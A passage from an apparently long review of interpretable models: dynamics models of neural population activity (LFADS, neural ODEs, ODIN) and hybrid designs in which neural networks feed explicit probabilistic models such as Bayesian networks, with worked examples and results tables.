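$$h_t = \text{RNN}(h_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad z_t = W^{\text{fac}} h_t, \qquad r_t = \exp(W^{\text{rate}} z_t), \qquad y_t \sim \text{Poisson}(r_t).$$

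The two linear maps also include offsets. The initial state $h_0$ and the inputs $u_t$ are latent variables with Gaussian priors. One recognition network reads the whole trial forwards and backwards to infer $h_0$. Another, called the controller, also receives the previous factors $z_{t-1}$ and infers an input for each time step. The ELBO contains a KL penalty for $h_0$ and one for every $u_t$. Sussillo and colleagues intend the penalty on inputs to limit them to times when the network's own dynamics cannot explain the spikes.

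LFADS estimates single-trial firing rates, a few smooth factors and the timing of possible inputs. The dynamics are harder to interpret because the factors are a projection of $h_t$ and have no update rule of their own. Finding fixed points requires a numerical search of the much larger space of $h$. *BrainWideBench* (2026) includes a version of LFADS as a baseline. This version corrupts a random part of the input during training and scores the reconstruction only on that part, so the network can't simply copy the spikes.

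A neural differential equation describes the flow field directly:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = W_2 \tanh(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2.$$

Its hidden layer can be as wide as the modeller likes without adding a single latent variable. A recurrent network doesn't allow this. The usual kind, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates its state by

$$h_t = q_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - q_t) \odot n_t, \qquad n_t = \tanh\big(r_t \odot (W_n h_{t-1} + b_n)\big),$$

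where $q_t$ and $r_t$ are gates between 0 and 1 that also depend on $h_{t-1}$. With $D$ units and no inputs, the rule has $3(D^2 + D)$ parameters, or 36 for three units. A neural differential equation with three latent variables and 128 hidden units has 899. A GRU can only gain flexibility by adding units, and every unit is also another latent variable.

### A test with a known answer

In *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) tested whether this difference affects what a scientist would conclude, using simulated neurons whose dynamics they knew. They began with the Arneodo system, which is mildly chaotic and has three variables and three fixed points. They projected its path onto ten artificial neurons with random weights, exponentiated the result to get firing rates, and drew Poisson spikes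 from those rates. This gave 1,600 segments of 70 time steps, with 1,280 used for training and 320 for validation.

The two kinds of model differed only in their dynamics. They had the same recognition network, which read a segment and output an initial state, and the same linear-exponential readout. The models were simpler than LFADS, with no inferred inputs or KL penalty, and the researchers trained each from five random starting points.

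They measured rate $R^2$ and state $R^2$. Rate $R^2$ is the share of variation in the true firing rates that the model reproduces, so it falls when the model misses something. State $R^2$ is the share of variance in the model's latent states that a linear function of the true states (with an offset) can explain, so it falls when the model contains something that the system lacks. For example, if a model recovers three true variables, each with variance 1, and adds two unrelated ones with variance 0.5 each, its state $R^2$ is $3/4$, however well it predicts the spikes. A model needs to do well on both measures, because one that recovered a single true variable and nothing else would have a perfect state $R^2$.

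The GRU needed ten latent variables to fit the data as well as a neural differential equation with three. Larger GRUs also fitted well, but their state $R^2$ stayed fairly flat and peaked at 0.69, with 50 units. The real system's state therefore couldn't linearly explain about 30% of the variance in even the best GRU's latent states. The neural differential equation with three variables reached a state $R^2$ of 0.94. The version with two variables couldn't represent the system, and the one with five did slightly worse than the one with three. Beyond five variables, state $R^2$ declined gradually.

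The errors were visible in the fixed points. A three-unit GRU learned unstable spirals where the true system has stable ones. A ten-unit GRU fitted the spikes, but its fixed points had many extra attracting directions. As a result, the recognition network could start a segment far from the true path, and the dynamics would pull the state back. The three-variable neural differential equation matched the true eigenvalues well overall.

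Versteeg and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other chaotic systems, the Rössler and Lorenz attractors, and on larger simulations with 100 neurons, including two systems with ten variables. The neural differential equation again needed fewer latent variables and recovered the states more accurately. On the Lorenz system, however, five or ten latent variables predicted spikes substantially better than the correct three, so choosing the number by fit would have given too many. Every model also did poorly at the central Lorenz fixed point, which few paths came near, and missed a Rössler fixed point far from the data.

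To see why the neural differential equation did better, the researchers removed its components one at a time. Unlike a GRU, it can have a hidden layer of any width, and it predicts the change in the state instead of the next state from scratch. Removing either feature hurt the fit badly and by a similar amount. Training on gradually longer stretches of data helped a little. Using continuous time hardly affected the fit and made training about four times slower.

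So the more expressive network gave the more interpretable model. This seems to contradict the usual trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability, but expressiveness and the number of latent variables are separate properties, which the GRU ties together. The 899 weights are no easier to read than those of the questionnaire decoder, but a scientist doesn't need to read them. With only three latent variables, they can plot the flow, find the fixed points and compute their eigenvalues.

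### How a model can fit and still be wrong

A circuit might have one latent variable that halves at every step, $z_{t+1} = 0.5z_t$. If a model of this circuit also includes a second variable, $v_{t+1} = 0.99v_t$, and its readout does not depend on $v_t$, it predicts the same spikes as a model with $z_t$ alone. But a scientist who inspects the larger model's dynamics will find an eigenvalue of 0.99, and might report that the circuit has a memory with a half-life of 69 steps.

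In this example the extra variable doesn't worsen the fit. In practice it can improve the fit, because the dynamics can use a variable that the readout doesn't use, for instance to correct a badly placed starting state. Training then favors models with features that the real system doesn't have. A readout prevents this if it is injective, meaning that different latent states always produce different firing rates.

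Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, built a model called ODIN around this idea. It combines a neural differential equation with a readout that pads the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, and then bends the result in 20 small steps:

$$a_0 = (z_t, 0, \dots, 0), \qquad a_{k+1} = a_k + 0.1 \cdot \text{MLP}(a_k), \qquad \text{rates} = \exp(a_{20}).$$

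MLP denotes a small neural network. Subtracting the same steps in reverse order approximately recovers the latent state, so little information is lost. The readout is strictly injective only if the network's output changes more slowly than its input. The researchers did not enforce this condition, but found that the small steps kept the readout close to injective.

They tested ODIN on the Arneodo system again, passing each of 12 neurons through its own S-shaped curve, from nearly straight to nearly a step. With three latent variables, the average state $R^2$ was 0.93 for ODIN, 0.89 with an ordinary neural readout and 0.70 with a linear one. The linear readout couldn't represent the curves, so the dynamics had to compensate for them. When the models had too many latent variables, the ordinary neural readout's state $R^2$ fell rapidly while ODIN's stayed high. A different injective readout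 gave similar results, which suggests that injectivity was responsible rather than some other detail of the design.

A separate test measured how many latent dimensions a linear readout uses. In models with ten latent variables, the readout used 3.74 on average, so about six dimensions had no effect on the predicted firing rates.

For real data they used a recording from the motor and premotor cortex of a monkey reaching around obstacles, which belongs to the Neural Latents Benchmark, a public collection for comparing such models. The models see the spikes of 137 neurons and have to predict those of 35 others. The score, in bits per spike, is

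$$\frac{\log_2 p(\text{spikes} \mid \text{predicted rates}) - \log_2 p(\text{spikes} \mid \text{average rates})}{\text{number of spikes}}.$$

| Model | Latent variables | Bits per spike |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 10 | 0.333 |
| Neural differential equation with linear readout | 25 | 0.287 |
| AutoLFADS | 10 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian-process factor analysis | 10 | 0.204 |

(AutoLFADS is LFADS with automatic tuning. Gaussian-process factor analysis assumes that the latent variables change smoothly but gives no rule for how they change.)

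ODIN clearly needs fewer latent variables for a given fit, though AutoLFADS with 100 latent variables fit the data better. The table is weaker evidence that ODIN's dynamics are right. An ordinary neural readout did about as well as ODIN on this recording, so the evidence for injectivity comes from the simulations. Versteeg and colleagues had to use the number of latent variables as their main measure of interpretability because nobody knows the monkey's true latent states.

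### Circuits that compute something

Chaotic systems such as Arneodo's, unlike the brain, perform no task and receive no input. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) therefore train artificial networks to do tasks, simulate spikes from their activity, and test whether other models can recover the dynamics. In one task, the network must store the sign of the latest pulse on each of three channels. The known solution has eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of signs, at the corners of a cube, with unstable fixed points along the edges.

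A linear dynamical system, which can't have separate stable states, failed on this task. It also failed on a set of 15 cognitive tasks, where it tended to produce answers before the memory period ended. GRUs and LFADS recovered the main shape of the activity in both cases. On a third task, controlling a simulated arm, the linear model looked as good as the others. But every model had received the true sensory signals, which already contained much of the structure, so this success is only weak evidence that the linear model captured the dynamics.

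The researchers fitted 35 neural differential equations to the memory task, with between 2 and 64 latent variables and the true inputs supplied. Models with only two latent variables missed features of the original network. As the number of latent variables grew, the fit improved and then levelled off, but the latent states contained more and more features that the original network lacked. The overall stability of the dynamics was closest to the original network's with 8 to 16 latent variables. A neural differential equation allows a small latent space, but the modeller still has to choose one.

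The most worrying result comes from a network that stored which of two stimuli it had received by shifting the timing of an oscillation. The latent activity LFADS inferred suggested a different mechanism, a difference in average firing rates. As the model grew, rate $R^2$ rose from 0.68 to 0.77 while state $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92, so choosing a model by fit would have favored the more misleading one. A state $R^2$ as high as 0.92 therefore doesn't guarantee the right account of how a circuit works.

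Duran Urriago (2025), in *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, found a related failure with an earlier version of the toolkit. Models of networks that judge streams of clicks could fit the data without preserving the networks' timescales. This error is serious because the timescale of a circuit that accumulates evidence determines how long a click influences the decision.

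These comparisons leave out the switching models. The toolkit's baselines are linear systems, GRUs, LFADS and neural differential equations, so it can't show whether an rSLDS or gpSLDS would have avoided both kinds of failure. Researchers also continue to develop linear models. Kujur and Monfared (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Reconstruction of High-Dimensional Neural Dynamics*, fit one to local field potentials, the summed electrical activity of many cells. Its reconstructions had correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with recordings from subjects outside its training data, and its eigenvalues can be read as oscillations and decay rates. But the method predicts each window of the signal from an earlier, overlapping window, which makes prediction easier, and the paper compares it only with other linear methods. The results don't show that a linear model would suffice for spikes.

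At the other extreme, transformers can reconstruct spikes without any recurrent dynamics, so they have no flow field to inspect. Kong and colleagues describe a compromise, a recurrent network with a low-rank weight matrix. The low rank lets researchers derive the network's fixed points mathematically instead of searching for them.

### Does the circuit remember, or does something else?

The recorded neurons receive signals from thousands of others that nobody is recording. Suppose the latent state is 0, jumps to 1 and stays there. One explanation is

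$$z_t = z_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad u = (1, 0, 0, 0),$$

in which the circuit receives one pulse and remembers it. Another is

$$z_t = u_t, \qquad u = (1, 1, 1, 1),$$

in which the circuit remembers nothing and some other part of the brain keeps sending the signal. The states are identical, so the spikes cannot distinguish the two, and an injective readout doesn't help.

The toolkit's researchers produced this failure in LFADS by hiding the memory task's true inputs and varying the KL penalty on the inferred inputs. Models with accurate and inaccurate inputs could have almost identical latent activity, and many with very inaccurate inputs scored well on both fit and simplicity, but only those with accurate inputs recovered the cube of fixed points. When the penalty was too low, the controller held the memory instead of the generator, which had none of the right fixed points. Raising the penalty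 fixed this, but when it was too high the model no longer fitted the data. Finding the best penalty required the true inputs, and that penalty is unlikely to be the best for another task.

### From simulated neurons to real ones

State $R^2$ and the accuracy of the inputs can't be measured for a real brain. Versteeg and colleagues offer cycle-consistency as a partial substitute for state $R^2$. It measures how well a model's latent states can be reconstructed from its own predicted firing rates, and it agreed closely with state $R^2$ on the memory task. Cycle-consistency can reveal latent activity that the readout ignores, but it misses an invented feature that affects the firing rates even slightly. No comparable check exists for the accuracy of the inputs.

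Simulations can show that a method fails under known conditions, and success in simulation makes a method more credible for circuits like the simulated one. But judging whether a real circuit resembles the simulated one requires much of the knowledge the model is supposed to supply, such as the number of latent variables, the form of the readout and the role of inputs. The toolkit's simulations also generate spikes from smooth firing rates, so they can't test whether exact spike timing matters to the computation.

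Some researchers instead train several models and trust the features the models have in common. This guards against accidents of a single training run, but less well against a bias that all the models share. In the 2022 study, the large GRUs developed the same kind of extra attracting directions on all three chaotic systems, so agreement among GRUs would have been misleading.

Intervening on the brain gives stronger evidence. If a model's fixed point is real, neural activity pushed away from it should return at the rate and in the direction that the eigenvalues predict, whereas an invented fixed point would not reliably predict the response. Versteeg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disturbed neurons with light and found that fixed points helped predict the circuit's behavior. Such tests, along with recordings from several connected areas, could also help separate a circuit's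 own dynamics from its inputs.

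## Neural networks that fill in an explicit probabilistic model

In the SVAE for mouse behaviour and the neural models of brain activity, a network inside the probabilistic model generates images or updates the latent state, and people cannot interpret that part. Another approach keeps the probabilistic model small and explicit, and uses the network only to supply its coefficients, variables or evidence. Inference in this readable model then produces the conclusion.

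### A separate linear model for each case

Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, predicted which clusters of households in Uganda were poor. They had satellite images and 65 survey variables, such as how reliable the water source was. A logistic regression on the survey is easy to read, but it applies the same weights everywhere, and the signs of poverty in a city may differ from those in a village. Their network therefore takes the images, which they call the context $c$, and outputs the coefficients $\theta$ of a regression for that particular place. The regression then predicts the outcome $y$ from the survey variables $x$:

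$$p(y \mid x, c) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p_w(\theta \mid c)\, d\theta,$$

where $w$ are the network's own weights. In the experiments the network outputs a single set of coefficients, $\theta = \phi(c)$, so the integral drops out. To stop these coefficients from varying wildly, the network has to build them from a shared dictionary of $K$ sparse regressions:

$$\phi(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k(c)\,\theta_k, \qquad \alpha_k(c) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k(c) = 1.$$

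Suppose that walls of unburnt brick have a coefficient of 0.2 in an urban regression and 1.1 in a rural one. If the network gives an area a weight of 0.9 on the rural regression and 0.1 on the urban one, the coefficient there is $0.9 \cdot 1.1 + 0.1 \cdot 0.2 = 1.01$, so unburnt brick walls multiply the odds of poverty by $e^{1.01} \approx 2.7$. An official can dispute that number without knowing how the network works.

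Al-Shedivat and colleagues deliberately kept the network out of the regression. In a graphical model with linear potentials, each parameter gives the strength of the association between two named variables. If a network transforms the inputs first or computes the potentials itself, the model becomes more powerful, but its parameters no longer describe relationships between those variables. Al-Shedivat and colleagues include the SVAE among the models with this drawback.

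They trained the poverty model on 500 household clusters and tested it on 142:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the images | 62.5% | 68.1 |
| Logistic regression on the survey | 75.7% | 82.2 |
| Ordinary neural network on both | 77.4% | 78.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 77.9% | 85.4 |
| Contextual explanation network | 81.5% | 84.2 |

(AUC is the percentage chance that a model ranks a poor cluster above one that is not poor. A mixture of experts averages the predictions of several regressions instead of their coefficients.)

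The contextual explanation network was the most accurate, but it classified only about five more clusters correctly than the mixture of experts, which had the better AUC. The network mostly used only two of the 16 regressions in its dictionary, one for urban areas and one for rural areas.

The design also did well on larger datasets. On 25,000 film reviews, a network that read the text and set the weights of a linear model over word counts had an error rate of 5.92%. The best earlier method in the comparison had an error rate of 5.94% and needed 50,000 additional unlabelled reviews. When the linear model used topics from an ordinary topic model instead of words, the error rose only to 6.25%. A reader could then see that the genre of a film hardly affected the prediction, while topics about acting and plot affected it strongly.

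For patients in intensive care, Al-Shedivat and colleagues replaced the regression with a chain-shaped graphical model that predicts survival week by week. At the time by which half the patients had died or left the study, it predicted survival correctly for 90.8% of them. The same graphical model scored 89.3% with fixed coefficients and 89.6% with a network inside it. The coefficients also helped the researchers find a mistake in the data. One influential variable recorded whether the patient had died in hospital, which revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict, so they removed it. Because the variables have names, a reader can see that the published charts still show large weights for the number of days until discharge and for being in a coma two months later, neither of which a doctor would know when the patient arrives.

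### Coefficients that contain the answer

Readable coefficients can still be meaningless. Suppose the satellite images alone reveal whether an area is poor. The network could then output a regression with an intercept of $+10$ for poor areas and $-10$ for others, and small, arbitrary weights on the survey variables. The coefficients would look like an explanation, but the households' answers would not change the prediction.

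Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this failure themselves and propose a remedy. If the coefficients give away the answer, the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \theta)$, which measures the uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once $\theta$ is known, is close to zero. They therefore add a term to the training objective that rewards a high value. They also prove that if the model's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the survey variables improve accuracy by at least

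$$\frac{H(Y \mid \theta) - 1}{\log_2(\text{number of classes})} - \varepsilon,$$

with the entropy in bits. With ten classes the entropy can be as high as 3.32 bits, so this guarantee can be useful. With two classes it cannot exceed 1 bit, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing.

For the two-class poverty task, Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimated entropies of about 0.77 and 0.72 for the urban and rural regressions and took these high values as a reason for confidence. But an entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a split of about 78 to 22, and 0.72 bits to one of 80 to 20. If the estimates describe the real households, someone who knew only which regression the network had picked could guess the class correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the full model. The images may reveal less than this, because the estimates are approximate and the regression on images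 alone was right only 62.5% of the time. The risk that the network's choice reveals the answer is greater in one of the two intensive-care datasets, because the network and the readable model received the same 50 variables.

Even so, the design has an advantage over explanations added to a finished network. LIME, a popular example, fits a simple model to a network's predictions near one case. When the researchers added heavy noise to the interpretable variables, LIME still produced linear models that matched the network's predictions almost perfectly. The contextual explanation network became less accurate, so a user could at least tell that the variables explained little.

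### A game solver in the decoder

A network's output has a more definite meaning if a later step can use it in only one way. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, apply this idea to a self-driving car that has to work out where an oncoming driver is going. Their model is a VAE with an unusual decoder:

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \theta = d(z), \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(h(\mathcal{T}(\theta)),\ \Sigma\big).$$

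The neural network $d$ turns the latent variable $z$ into $\theta$, the two coordinates of the other driver's goal. The solver $\mathcal{T}$ then computes a Nash equilibrium, a pair of paths such that neither driver would gain by changing only their own, and $h$ selects the positions the car can observe. In the game it solves, each driver wants to get close to a goal, use little steering and acceleration, and avoid the other car.

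Training requires no labels for the goals. If the network confused left with right, the solver would send the other car the wrong way and the model would fit the observed path badly. Unlike an ordinary latent variable, the goal therefore can't be scrambled without worsening the fit. The 16-dimensional $z$ can be, and Jain and colleagues give it no physical interpretation.

A simulated motorway provided a good check on the meaning of $\theta$, which in this case was the desired speed of the car behind. The model recovered the two-peaked distribution of desired speeds without being given those speeds. When a slower car in front kept the desired speed from having a visible effect, the posterior remained broad, as it should.

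The researchers then simulated 1,500 encounters at an intersection. In the most dangerous ones, the other driver turned left and arrived first. A car that planned with the whole posterior never collided, while one that used only the most probable goal collided in 0.8% of cases. A car that used a maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores how common each goal is, collided in 17.1%.

In these experiments, the simulated drivers played the same game that the decoder contained. A real driver might be lost or looking at a phone, but the network would still output whatever goal best fitted the path. The model also stops using the solver after training. This lets it draw 1,000 possible goals in about 7 milliseconds, but the solver no longer tests each one against the observed path.

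In one experiment, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. Giving the network a camera image reduced collisions in the dangerous encounters from 1.57% to zero. The network still output a goal, but it had learned to infer that goal from the car's colour. On a road where colour was unrelated to direction, it would probably make confident mistakes, and the goal's two coordinates would not show why.

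### The Glassbox proposal

With language models, the readable part can be a Bayesian network whose variables a person has already named. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, proposes this arrangement, called the Glassbox Framework, for decisions such as whether someone qualifies for a state benefit. It would work as follows:

1. Experts and legal authorities draw up a Bayesian network of the statutory conditions before any applications arrive.
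2. A language model reads an application and proposes a value for each variable.
3. These values enter the network as uncertain evidence, so the network's own probabilities can outweigh them.
4. If the values fit together badly, the network triggers a more specific question to the language model.
5. The network computes the probability that the applicant qualifies, and a language model puts the result into words. The institution keeps the whole calculation for audits and appeals.

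Leonelli illustrates this with a hypothetical applicant:

| Condition | Language model's reading | Probability in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | Yes, with high confidence | 0.91 |
| Resident | Confirmed | 0.97 |
| Enough contributions | 18 months confirmed | 0.88 |
| No regular income | Unclear, then resolved by a second question | 0.83 |
| Eligible | None | 0.87 |

An applicant who disagreed with the outcome could challenge one line of the table, such as the contributions, or question how the four probabilities were combined. If the benefit required all four conditions, the probability of eligibility could not exceed 0.83, the smallest of the four. The figure of 0.87 therefore implies that some applicants can qualify with a condition unmet, which may or may not be correct under the law. Nobody could raise this objection if a language model had simply answered "eligible".

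Leonelli argues for this architecture but does not claim to have built it, so there are no results to evaluate. Its weakest point, which Leonelli acknowledges, is the translation from language into variables. Applicants describe unemployment in many ways, and the same phrase can relate to different variables in different files. If the language model regularly missed the relevant wording, the network could draw systematically wrong conclusions even though its structure was sound. Leonelli warns that people might trust such a result more than a bare answer because it comes with an orderly calculation.

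The follow-up questions may also introduce a bias toward expected answers, because the network asks them only when a reading looks unlikely. For example, it would recheck a reading that an unemployed person has some freelance income, which is unusual but possible, while leaving a wrong reading unchecked if it looked normal.

### A test on simulated patient records

Rabaey, Tench and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence*, tested a similar arrangement with small text classifiers in place of a large language model. They used 10,000 artificial patients, each with a table of diagnoses and background facts and a doctor's note describing symptoms. Experts drew the Bayesian network's graph, and the researchers estimated its probabilities from the tables. A separate classifier for each symptom then took the note as input.

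The classifier's output enters the network as virtual evidence, the same device that Leonelli recommends. Suppose the network gives a symptom a probability of 0.2 from the patient's table and the classifier gives it 0.9. The symptom's presence then has a weight of $0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.18$ and its absence a weight of $0.1 \cdot 0.8 = 0.08$, so the combined probability is $0.18/0.26 \approx 0.69$. A reader can check this step without knowing why the classifier produced 0.9.

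Rabaey and colleagues also added a "consistency node", which learns from the training data whether the classifier or the Bayesian network is more often right when they disagree. These are the results for the two hardest symptoms after training on 8,000 patients. Average precision measures how well a model ranks patients with the symptom above the others, and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Pain | Fever |
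|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network without the note | 0.352 | 0.547 |
| Text classifier without the table | 0.861 | 0.939 |
| One neural network for both | 0.868 | 0.950 |
| Bayesian network with virtual evidence | 0.883 | 0.956 |
| The same, with the consistency node | 0.874 | 0.952 |

Here, the more interpretable combination was also slightly more accurate than the single neural network. Its advantage over the text classifier alone grew when the researchers deleted about half the descriptions of symptoms from the test notes. For pain, the text classifier fell to 0.752 and the Bayesian network with virtual evidence to 0.787. With only 100 training patients, however, the combination did worse than the text classifier alone, because the Bayesian network's own probabilities were poor.

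The most worrying cases were patients who had a symptom that the note didn't mention. The text classifier had learned to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. For pain, its errors were about as large as if it had given all of these patients a 7% probability of having the symptom. The equivalent probability for the Bayesian network without the note was 23%. Combining the two through virtual evidence gave an equivalent of about 5%, worse than either alone, because the classifier's confident but wrong evidence overwhelmed the Bayesian network. Adding the consistency node only brought the errors back to the level of the text classifier.

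Virtual evidence may be part of the problem. Its formula treats the classifier's output as a likelihood, but a trained classifier's output already reflects how rare a symptom is. Multiplying that output by the network's prior counts the rarity twice, which would explain why the combination did better when a symptom was absent and worse when it was present. An auditor can find this kind of error because the formula is explicit.

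The experiment used a single simulated dataset, generated by a process with the same form as the Bayesian network. Data from real patients would not match the network's form so closely.

### Factors and probabilities from a language model

The Bayesian network for internal medicine took years of expert work, so researchers have tried to get its ingredients from language models. In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a language model to propose the variables as well as their values. One example is whether to build a charging station at a certain place. The language model first lists factors that could matter, without seeing the details of any location. It then says which outcome each value of a factor supports, and rates 128 random combinations of values on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The method turns these ratings into numbers and fits a probability $p_j$ for each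 value, using the rule

$$p(\text{build} \mid f) = \frac{\prod_j p_j}{\prod_j p_j + \prod_j (1 - p_j)}.$$

Suppose the only factors are traffic and power supply, and each contributes 0.75 when favourable and 0.25 when not. A busy road with a good power supply gives $0.75^2/(0.75^2 + 0.25^2) = 0.90$. If the description mentions only the busy road, the method averages over the two possible power supplies, which gives $(0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.70$. A planner can see how each factor contributed and replace any $p_j$. But the rule assumes that factors don't overlap. If the language model listed "busy road" and "many passing cars" separately, the same fact would count twice.

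Feng and colleagues tested the probabilities on 350 pairs of facts that favoured the same outcome. People judged which fact was stronger, or whether they were equal. Each method assigned each fact a probability separately, and was scored on whether these probabilities ranked the facts as people did. BIRD's agreement with people (F1) was 0.59, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 0.29 when it reasoned step by step and then stated a probability. It scored 0.54 when it saw both facts at once and chose between them, so it could compare facts much better than its separate probabilities suggested. A version of BIRD that kept every $p_j$ at its starting value of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 still scored 0.57, so most of the gain came from listing and combining factors, and little came from fitting their probabilities.

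The gains were smaller when the task was only to choose the more likely outcome. These are the percentages of correct choices, compared with step-by-step reasoning by the same language model:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1, BIRD | Llama 3.1, direct | Llama 2, BIRD | Llama 2, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TODAY (order of events) | 74.3 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| PLASMA (planning) | 73.0 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 76.8 |
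| COMMON2SENSE (common sense) | 92.3 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 93.8 |

With Llama 2, using the explicit model lowered the score by almost five points on the easiest benchmark. The comparison also leaves out cases in which the language model could not match the description to any factor, so it covers only cases BIRD can handle. All these language models are old, and current ones may be much better at estimating probabilities directly.

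Feng and colleagues had no correct probabilities to compare with. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) addressed this by hiding the probability tables of 80 published Bayesian networks and asking language models such as GPT-4o to fill them in. The answers were closer to the published tables than random or uniform probabilities were, and better than estimates based on how likely the model was to produce the words of a statement.

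Nafar and colleagues then treated each answer as a prior worth $\alpha$ imaginary observations. If the language model gives a state probability $q_i$ and the data contain it $c_i$ times out of $n$, the estimate becomes

$$p_i = \frac{\alpha q_i + c_i}{\alpha + n}.$$

If a language model puts a smoker's risk of cancer at 0.20, a dataset has 3 cases among 10 smokers, and $\alpha$ is 10, the estimate is $(2 + 3)/20 = 0.25$. Using the language model's estimate as the prior worked better than using a uniform prior, even with a large amount of data. The formula also shows how much of each estimate came from the language model and how much from the patient data.

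This evidence is encouraging, but the language models may have seen some of the published networks during training, and published tables are not always correct. The method also depends on labels. A name like "X1" doesn't indicate what a node represents, so the researchers supplied descriptions, which GPT-4o extracted from the original papers. They took the graph itself as given.

Neural networks can also help fill in probabilistic programs, which can express more than a fixed graph. In DeepProbLog, which Rabaey and colleagues discuss, a neural network supplies uncertain facts to a program of logical rules. These facts cannot have causes of their own, so they cannot include most symptoms. Feng and colleagues cite work on translating ordinary language into probabilistic programs. A reader can inspect such a program line by line, but still has to judge whether it matches the meaning of the original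 sentence.

### Checking what goes in

A Bayesian network always gives the same answer to the same inputs. Leonelli counts stability across similar cases among Glassbox's advantages, but the final decision will be stable only if the language model extracts the same values from similar files. Stability therefore depends partly on how one obtains the probabilities. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) reports that the probability a language model assigns to a sentence is highly sensitive to paraphrasing, sentence length and how the software splits the text into pieces. In an example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), these raw probabilities favoured one state almost exclusively, while an independent reference model favoured another. Asking the language model directly for a probability tends to give better-calibrated answers, but different language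 models can still apply very different standards to the same question, as they did when judging topics. An agency could test for stability by rewording an application several times and checking whether the extracted values change.

Information can also bypass the named variables. Joint training encourages this in a contextual explanation network, because encoding the answer in the coefficients is an easy way to reduce the error. Rabaey and colleagues removed that incentive by training each classifier only to recognise its own symptom. Yet a classifier could still infer breathlessness from a mention of asthma in the note, and the Bayesian network would then count the asthma twice. Virtual evidence assumes that the note depends on the patient's condition only through the symptom, but training a neural classifier this way does not enforce that assumption.

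BIRD leaves less room for such leaks. Its language model can output only that a description implies a particular value of a factor or that it implies none, so no finely graded number passes between the two parts. But the method also discards any uncertainty about how to read the description, so a vague hint that a road is busy counts either fully or not at all.

Despite these worries, people can often check a named input without understanding the network that produced it. A clerk can compare "18 months of contributions" with the payment records, and a doctor can ask the patient about pain. The oncoming driver's goal becomes obvious a few seconds later. Coefficients are harder to check, because no record contains the correct weight for unburnt brick in a particular village. An auditor can only change the survey answers and see whether the prediction responds sensibly.
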